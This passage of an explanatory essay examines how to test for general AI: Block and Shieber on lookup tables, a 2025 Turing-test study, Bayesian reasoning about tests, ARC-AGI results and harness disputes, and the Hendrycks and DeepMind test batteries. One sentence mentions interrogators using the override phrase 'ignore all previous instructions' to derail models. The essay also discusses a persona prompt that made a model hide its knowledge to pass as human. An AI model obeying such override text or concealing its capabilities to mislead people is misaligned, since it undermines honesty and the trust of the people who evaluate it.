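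In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test without any intelligence. A huge team of programmers first writes down every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly, for example in the manner of Block's Aunt Bertha. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as good as Aunt Bertha's, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

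One objection to Block's argument is that nobody could build his machine. By his own rough estimate, an hour's test would require about 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that this doesn't matter, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, and a single imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition.

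That answer works against a definition but not against Moor's reading, because someone who wants to know whether an actual machine is intelligent can disregard machines that couldn't exist. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) calculated how long a conversation a look-up table could sustain. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^n possible conversations of n characters, and the table needs at least that many bits of storage. Shieber put a generous ceiling of 10^200 bits on the storage capacity of the universe, which is just under 2^670. A table that filled the universe would therefore fail after about 670 characters, which is some 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

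The same arithmetic applies to real systems. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits, or roughly 2^43. A table of that size would cover only 43 characters of conversation, or eight or nine words, so such a model isn't looking up whole conversations during a five-minute chat.

A machine could still fake intelligence in other ways. Block pointed out that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only has to do as well as most people might pass with a modest store of replies and a bag of tricks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that ruling out the giant table doesn't rule out every other unintelligent method. Shieber claimed only to have answered Block's argument, and left open whether another objection would succeed.

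Robert French objected in 1990 that an intelligent machine could fail the test. He argued that the test guarantees only "culturally-oriented" intelligence, because an interrogator can ask questions that depend on having lived as a human. One of his examples was to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a new breakfast cereal. People who share a language and grew up seeing similar cereal brands will give similar ratings without being able to explain them. An intelligent machine with a different history would give odd ratings and fail.

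French is right that the test can fail an intelligent machine, as Turing had conceded, but this doesn't show that an unintelligent machine could pass. French also expected that no machine would ever pass without experiencing the world as people do. He seems to have been too confident, at least about short conversations, because people's associations leave traces in what they write, and language models learn from an enormous amount of that writing.

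### The 2025 experiment

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 people, 126 of them psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 of them workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

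Some models received a persona prompt, instructions to behave like a particular kind of person. The version for the Prolific games described a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, mostly answers in fewer than five words, leaves out full stops and doesn't know much about the world. The researchers had tried five prompts and seven models in an earlier study and kept the best performers. A program delayed each reply to imitate reading, thinking and typing. For comparison, they included OpenAI's older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks keywords out of what a person types and turns them into questions.

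| System | Students | Prolific workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The percentages are the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human, so random guessing would give 50%. With the persona, interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. That result is fairly solid, because the researchers ran the Prolific games to replicate the student ones. Llama's result is weaker, because it did significantly better than chance only on Prolific.

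Turing's forecast set a much lower pass mark. If interrogators are right no more than 70% of the time, the machine needs to win only 30% of its games. GPT-4.5 and Llama reached 30% overall even without the persona, though not among the students. ELIZA came within three percentage points of it on Prolific. Reaching a mark that a keyword program from the 1960s nearly reached is weak evidence of intelligence, although some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude, not because it seemed clever.

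For Dennett's argument, the interrogators' questions matter more than the scores. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they made a strange remark or tried a known trick for derailing language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. One of the better reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something, which fits the persona prompt's instruction not to have extensive knowledge. French had feared that the test would fail intelligent machines for not being human enough, and here a model improved its score by hiding much of what it could do.

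Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. The wider reaction was similar. In *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025), SelfAwarePatterns describes a Nature article which noted that language models had killed the test and asked whether a replacement is needed. Many of the people quoted in the article dismissed Turing's whole idea, which SelfAwarePatterns considers a mistake.

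According to Firschein, Dennett concluded that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions are everywhere. His supporters can reasonably argue that the 2025 test, five minutes of small talk with a student, was one of them. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor set a much harder version in 2002, when they bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Under their rules, three judges would each interview every contestant for two hours. A pass under those rules would be much stronger evidence than the 2025 result. But this defence of the Turing test is empty if its supporters call a version weak only after a machine has passed it.

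### Bayes' rule for a single test

Bayes' rule turns the question of how much a pass should change someone's mind into arithmetic. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if general) / P(pass if not general)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is general, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If 95% of general systems would pass the test, and so would 50% of those that aren't general, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, and the odds after a pass are 0.25 × 1.9 = 0.475. That is a probability of 0.475/1.475, or 32%, so the system is still probably not general even though it passed.

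The result depends mostly on how many non-general systems would pass. The next table changes only that number.

| Share of non-general systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 96% |
| 5% | 19 | 83% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 54% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| 95% | 1 | 20% |

Making the test easier for general systems wouldn't solve the problem. If all of them passed and half the other systems did too, the ratio would be 2 and the probability would reach only 33%.

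The philosophers' positions bear on different numbers in the formula. Dennett believed that almost no narrow system could pass a proper test, which corresponds to the top row. Block showed that the share of narrow systems that could pass can't logically be zero, but his example is a machine too big for the universe, so it adds nothing to the share in practice. French's point concerns the 95% chance that a general system passes, since one that hasn't lived as a human might fail. A system that refuses to pretend to be human might also fail. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with one prompt and 36% with another, so a capable system's chance of passing also depends heavily on its instructions.

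The rule also suggests calling a test decisive if its likelihood ratio is large enough to outweigh the differences between reasonable starting probabilities. Suppose a sceptic starts at 5% and an enthusiast at 50%. A pass with a ratio of 1.9 moves them to 9% and 66%, which are further apart in percentage points than before. A pass with a ratio of 95 moves them to 83% and 99%. For a pass to be decisive, the two people also have to mean the same thing by "general" and agree on the ratio, and that agreement is usually harder to get than the test result.

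### Training for the test

A test's likelihood ratio doesn't stay the same once people know what the test is. A company that wants a pass can collect similar questions, train on them and keep the version that scores best. The share of non-general systems that pass then rises, which moves the test down the table until the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence of generality. Dennett's example of a small town that hires an orchestra belongs in the bottom row.

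This happened to the Turing test long before language models. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019, rewarded the most humanlike program, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that people built the entries only to win it. The first winner, PC Therapist, fooled half of its judges in 1991. A later program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian writing in a second language, which excused its mistakes. It fooled a third of its judges in 2014, and some people announced that it had passed the test.

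The persona prompt in the 2025 experiment is a milder case. It roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model, so the difference between a clear pass and a clear fail can't have been a difference in general ability. Jones and Bergen reply that it doesn't really matter whether the model or the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit, and that taking on roles easily is part of what makes a model flexible. That is a fair defence of the claim that the model passed, but it doesn't restore the likelihood ratio, because a few lines of instructions can evidently supply what the interrogators were looking for.

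Running the test many times doesn't help much either. Shieber compares repeated questioning to throwing darts at a board to estimate how much of it is red. If a machine answers sensibly in 75 of 100 randomly chosen conversations, the chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations is about 1 in 500. Repetition therefore rules out luck, but the calculation assumes that the conversations are a random sample of all possible ones, and in 2025 most of them were small talk. Shieber's extreme case is the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects that the machine can handle. The transcript looks impressive but doesn't show whether the machine can handle other subjects.

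A tester can raise the ratio again by asking questions nobody could have prepared for, as the ARC-AGI tests try to do. Combining tests that fail in different ways can also help. Both approaches take more work than reusing a famous exam, and each has its own problems.

### Chess, vision and moving goalposts

Experts have a poor record of guessing which tasks require general intelligence. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be a general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second and could only play chess.

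In the 1980s the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for tasks thought to be as hard as the whole of AI. She modelled it on NP-complete problems in computer science, where a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all of them. Erik Mueller stated explicitly in his 1987 doctoral thesis that solving any one AI problem would make it possible to solve the rest. People considered computer vision, translation and language understanding AI-complete. By 2015, image-recognition networks with no other skills could sort photographs into a thousand categories with fewer mistakes than the usual estimate for a person.

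Even the kind of question Dennett relied on turned out to be an unreliable test of general intelligence. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed an alternative to Turing's test, built from pairs like the one about the parade permit. By 2019, language models that few people would have called general answered about 90% of a standard set correctly.

These experts reasoned from people, whose abilities tend to come together, and concluded that a skill such as chess required the other abilities. In terms of Bayes' rule, they assumed that almost no non-general system could pass because they couldn't think of a narrow method, though they knew only that nobody had found one yet. Block had imagined a narrow method, but it was too large to build. Engineers found smaller ones, such as fast search for chess and statistical patterns in millions of labelled pictures for vision.

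The tasks also became narrower when people turned them into tests. Seeing ordinarily includes noticing that a cup is about to fall off a table, but the scored test required only the right label for a photograph. Conversation similarly became five minutes of chat. Success at the narrower task then made headlines as success at the broader one.

Sceptics are sometimes right to change their criteria for general intelligence after a machine meets them, though enthusiasts complain that this is moving the goalposts. Deep Blue showed that a narrow system can play world-class chess, so anyone who had treated chess as a sign of general intelligence needed to lower the likelihood ratio they gave it. Sceptics have less reason to change their criteria when the system that passes can also write programs, translate and explain tax law. GPT-4.5 can do all of these, and that breadth is better evidence of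 generality than its score in the imitation game.

Under Bayes' rule, a sceptic can't treat failing a test as proof that AGI hasn't arrived and also say that passing it would mean nothing. If general and non-general systems are equally likely to pass, they are also equally likely to fail, so neither result is evidence. But one result can be stronger evidence than the other. In the worked example, a failure would cut the probability from 20% to about 2%, whereas a pass would raise it only to 32%. A sceptic can therefore say that failing some simple task counts heavily against a system and that passing it would count only a little in its favour.

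## ARC-AGI: testing whether a system can learn something new

Chess lost its value as a sign of general intelligence once engineers had built machines that could only play chess. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that any test of a fixed skill will lose its value too, because developers can write their own understanding of the task into the program or give it more practice than any person could get. OpenAI relied on practice for the video game Dota 2. Its system beat the world champions in 2019 after about 45,000 years of simulated play, but within days of the public being able to play against it, some players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

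Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without some of its weights, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill reached × D / (P + E)]

P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts. E is the relevant experience it gets while learning. D is the generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution that experience did not already contain. If two systems become equally good at an equally unfamiliar task, but one needed 2 units of knowledge and experience combined and the other needed 20, the first scores ten times as high. A program with built-in chess knowledge and millions of practice games has a large denominator, so it scores low even if it plays perfect chess.

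The full version measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs involved. No general method can find those lengths, so nobody can calculate the score of a real system. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word.

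Chollet's puzzle collection, now called ARC-AGI, is a practical substitute for the formula. The puzzles require only what nearly everyone learns in early childhood, for instance that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. This keeps P small and roughly equal for everyone. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits E. Each also has its own rule, so practice on other puzzles should help little.

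### One puzzle

In one of the published puzzles, the examples show black grids with a few coloured cells, each next to a finished version. The solver has to work out what changed and do the same to a new grid. This small grid follows the same rule, with R for red, B for blue, Y for yellow and O for orange:

```
Before                After
. . . . . . . .       . Y . Y . . . .
. . R . . . . .       . . R . . O . .
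. . . . . B . .       . Y . Y O B O .
. . . . . . . .       . . . . . O . .
```

The red cell gains yellow cells at its corners, and the blue one gains orange cells at its sides. Other examples contain cells of a third colour that gain nothing, so the rule applies only to red and blue. These details rule out the simpler guess that every coloured cell grows a border. Most people work this out within a minute. An answer earns credit only if every cell is right, the same all-or-nothing scoring that made arithmetic ability seem to improve suddenly in the examples in the second section.

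### From still puzzles to games

| Version | Released | Human results | Early machine score | Later machine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 97% and 98% for two testers | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% (June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | at least two people solved each task | 24% (2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | people solved every game | 0.51% (March 2026) | 99.9% (September 2026) |

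The first version remained hard for AI systems for years. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and language models did badly even as they grew. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that these models could recall and blend patterns from their training text but could not work out an unfamiliar rule. Reasoning models were able to do this, and in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation.

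Whether o3 had overtaken people depends on which people it is compared with. It scored well above the average of about 64% that Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University had found for ordinary participants on one public set of the puzzles. But it scored below the two testers whose results appear in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, who got 97% and 98%. On ARC Prize's list of results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed both testers by June 2026. The date when AI overtook people on these puzzles can therefore differ by as much as a year and a half between two reasonable human baselines.

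ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids, but its tasks require longer reasoning, with several rules that interact or apply in sequence. A typical task takes a person about 300 seconds, up from 30. In the 2025 competition, where entries had to run on limited hardware without internet access, the best score was 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85%, the mark for the grand prize, and the winner reached 91.25%.

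By then, the foundation had concluded that developers could train models specifically to do well on its puzzles. A company can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. While testing Google's Gemini 3, the foundation's staff noticed that the model's reasoning used ARC's colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt neither explained the code nor mentioned ARC. The model's training data evidently included plenty of ARC material.

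According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in 2026. The model is about one five-thousandth the size of the Llama model in the 2025 Turing test. Aguilera Briones objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence, and this score from such a small model makes the objection hard to dismiss.

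### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with short video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. The foundation wanted practice on one game to help little with another, so it checked whether a single program could solve two games with much less code than two separate programs would need. If it could, the games were probably too alike. *Schema* (2026) reports that there are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55.

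The score compares how many moves the system and people take to finish a level. If people typically take h moves and the system takes a, the system earns (h/a)² of the available credit, up to a cap, so a system that takes twice as many moves as people gets 25%. The number of moves serves as a measure of experience, the E in Chollet's formula. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the test does not penalise thinking between moves.

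An ordinary person would score less than 100%. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, but h is the median only among those who finished the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Models at first scored far below that. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on July 9 and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24. On September 2, less than six months after the games came out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published two very different scores for it.

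### One model, two scores

Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9% with a second harness. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The second, called the "provider adapter", also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off.

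OpenAI had complained in July that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the history grew. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history roughly tripled the model's score on the public games and cut the amount of text it wrote to a sixth. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings so that comparisons between companies are fair.

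| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness can change which model scores higher. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but loses by 2 points when both models keep their reasoning.

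The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory in July and scored 38.3%, so most of the gain from there to 99.9% must come from the newer model, Astra. But memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With its effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, far more than it managed at maximum effort in the standard harness. That is a strange result for a test of working things out on the spot. Astra may have done its reasoning in the notes, or it may have practised on many similar games in training, but the scores can't distinguish these explanations.

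Which score to use depends on the question. Comparing models from different companies requires a common interface, but someone asking whether a threshold has been crossed should care about the best system that people can actually use, and OpenAI sells its models with these memory features. The adapter is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who did not forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize also defends the standard harness because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, a standard that Astra fell well short of.

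Harnesses should not all be treated alike, though. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a July paper by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With this software, unchanged Claude models scored 99% on the public games at least five weeks before Astra's release, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. The researchers had supplied part of the method for learning an unfamiliar game, which a general-purpose memory does not do. In Chollet's terms, that part is a prior and belongs in the denominator.

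### Fewer moves than people

In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

The score measures efficiency in moves, but not in money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. The score also leaves out P, the system's prior knowledge. The designers tried to make prior knowledge irrelevant by inventing new games, but Astra had seen far more text and had far more practice than any person. Astra has shown that it can learn these games from less experience of them than people need, which is a large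 part of what Chollet asked for in 2019, but counting moves cannot establish whether it does so from less knowledge overall.

ARC Prize called the result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but did not call Astra AGI. When it released the games, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reasons still hold: the games are small, each has a definite goal, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. OpenAI's president was less restrained at Astra's launch, as the first section described.

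Several other models have since passed 97%, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%. Systems that anyone can download and run on modest hardware are not far behind. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics processor for nine hours. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, which will focus on inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

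The foundation says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it always expected to need new ones. Each has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 a little over one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months, even though the foundation set up its own game studio to make it.

### When nobody can find an easy task that machines fail

Chollet has also suggested a way to recognise AGI without relying on any particular test. After o3's result in December 2024, he wrote that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Walsh's prediction about Astra and an eight-year-old, in the first section, is based on much the same idea.

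For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google looked for such tasks. They collected elementary mistakes that people had posted on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants.

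The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every variant. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

The criterion doesn't specify which of these results to use. Almost nothing in the exam is hard for the best five models if "hard for AI" means that a model usually fails, but plenty is if it means that a model sometimes fails. People also miscount mugs now and then, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard of consistency. The researchers built each group of four questions from a starting question that at least one of five models got wrong in May or June 2026, so the exam probably overstates how often those models fail at simple things in general. Even so, the best models now get nearly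 all of the exam right on the first try.

Results from other recent tests are clearer. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise a whole from scattered visual cues. On one of its 12 kinds of task, people scored 89% and the best model 18%. On another, the best model scored 88% and people 71%. Only seven people took part, but the 71-point gap on the first task is too large for the small sample to explain. By Chollet's criterion, at least as applied to the models in that study, AGI had not arrived by November 2026.

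Whether this should count against general intelligence is less clear. A blind person would fail every question about mugs and neon signs, but nobody would conclude that the person lacks general intelligence. A system with all these failures could still be AGI if AGI means the ability to reason and learn, but not if it means the ability to take over most human work, because so much of that work involves looking at things.

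It also matters whether one system or every system has to fail a task. *HumanVQA* (2026) gave the same questions about pictures to people and to eleven strong models. For 518 of the questions, at least 85% of people answered correctly. About half of these were missed by at least one model, but only two were missed by nine or more. An opponent who may study one particular model will keep finding its weak spots for a long time. Finding questions that are easy for people but that nearly every strong model fails is already much harder, at least in this collection.

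Read literally, the criterion covers every task anyone could think of, so one good counterexample can disprove it, but no number of failed searches can prove it. A failed search is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google opened a three-week contest alongside its exam, with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the leading models still fail. Suppose that such a contest has a 90% chance of finding an easy task that machines fail if any exist. If it finds none, the likelihood ratio in favour of there being none is 1/0.1, or 10, and someone who thought this 20% likely before the contest should now think it 71% likely.

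A second contest in which nobody found a task would add less evidence if the same people looked in the same places. The 90% is also a guess, and it would have been a bad one in the past, because most people testing early language models didn't notice their weakness at ARC puzzles. The evidence is stronger when there are many searchers, when they are well paid and different from one another, and when they were finding such tasks easily until recently. Anyone who uses the criterion will also recognise AGI late, because nobody can tell that a successful search was the last one until later searches have failed.

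## Batteries of tests, and how far any finite battery can certify generality

No single task can establish that a system is an AGI, so a tester needs a battery, which is a set of tests covering many abilities. The battery's designer has to choose which abilities to test, how many tasks to include and how to combine the scores, and each choice can change the verdict.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

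Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AGI to match the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of test results by finding groups of tests on which the same people did well and treating each group as the sign of an ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard list has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and built ten components from the rest.

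| Component, 10 points each | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
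| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, write and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A total of 100 would mean AGI. The battery lists task descriptions rather than fixed questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. That makes it harder for a company to train on the answers, but it also lets two graders arrive at different totals.

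Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Changing the weights has a fairly modest effect on GPT-5's score. It would be 60% without the speed component and about 48% if long-term memory storage were counted three times.

Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, and Laura Hiscott examined GPT-5's missing points in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They thought many of its reasoning errors were really errors of perception. On a visual IQ test, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the same puzzles were written out as text. GPT-5 also scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test where people average 88.9%, and the best models barely beat chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close these gaps, and thought only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough. Khoja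 gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model* still used the original scores in November. The 57% therefore describes a model more than a year old. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models would gain points for reasoning, and Humanity's First Exam suggests that they would still lose some for vision. Neither result shows whether newer models can remember a conversation from a week earlier.

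### Whether notes count as memory

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because their parameters stay fixed after training, so each new session starts without any trace of the last. Developers get around this by giving the model a long record of earlier work to read. They also connect it to a search engine so that it invents fewer facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading a long record takes a lot of computation and won't work for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

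Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) take nearly the opposite view. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, they recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

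DeepMind's approach seems better for a definition based on behaviour. The Hendrycks battery tests whether a system can recall a grocery list or a story after a delay, and a system that does so reliably from its notes has done the task. If notes fail over weeks of work, a test that lasts weeks will show it. Someone who defines AGI by its internal workings has more reason to look at how the system remembers.

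### DeepMind's levels

The Hendrycks battery gives one number, whereas DeepMind's earlier scheme, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), places a system on a grid. The rows show depth, or how well the system performs, and the two columns show breadth, either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
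|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | none |

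A tester would rate a general system by comparing it with people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and finding the highest level it reaches on most of them. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI". They thought the next level, "Competent AGI", came closest to what many earlier definitions meant by AGI.

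The Competent AGI level is more demanding than it sounds, because its percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. A system's translations are compared with those of people who can translate, and its programs with those of people who can program. Nobody is as good as the median skilled person at most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI would have a broader range of abilities than any human being.

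The scheme doesn't specify the tasks or the share of them that a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They also write that a tester can show that a system is not AGI simply by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This doesn't quite fit with a pass mark below 100%, because a few failures wouldn't disqualify a system unless they exceeded the permitted share.

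*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the two columns treat breadth as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. Others have written their own criteria. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses a list that the consultancy drew up in August 2025. It also objects that Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks battery, has since argued from ten different requirements.

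### Profiles in place of levels

DeepMind's 2026 framework is closer to a battery. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They leave out speed, to which Hendrycks and colleagues give ten points, because it depends partly on hardware.

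Testers would give the system a range of unpublished, independently checked tasks for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of error.

Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would amount to AGI, but they describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. Far fewer than half of the people in the sample would meet that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. Even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one in 11 would.

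So far the profiles are hypothetical. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were working with academics to fill them.

### The rule that combines the scores

Suppose that system A scores 100% on eight abilities and 0% on the other two, while system B scores 80% on all ten.

| Rule | System A | System B |
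|---|---|---|
| Average | 80% | 80% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 80% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 80% |
| Share of abilities at 90% or better | 80% | 0% |

The two systems have the same average score. B ranks higher if they are compared by their lowest score, but A ranks higher if we count the abilities above a high bar, which is roughly how DeepMind's levels work. Further testing wouldn't settle which system is more general, because the scores aren't in dispute.

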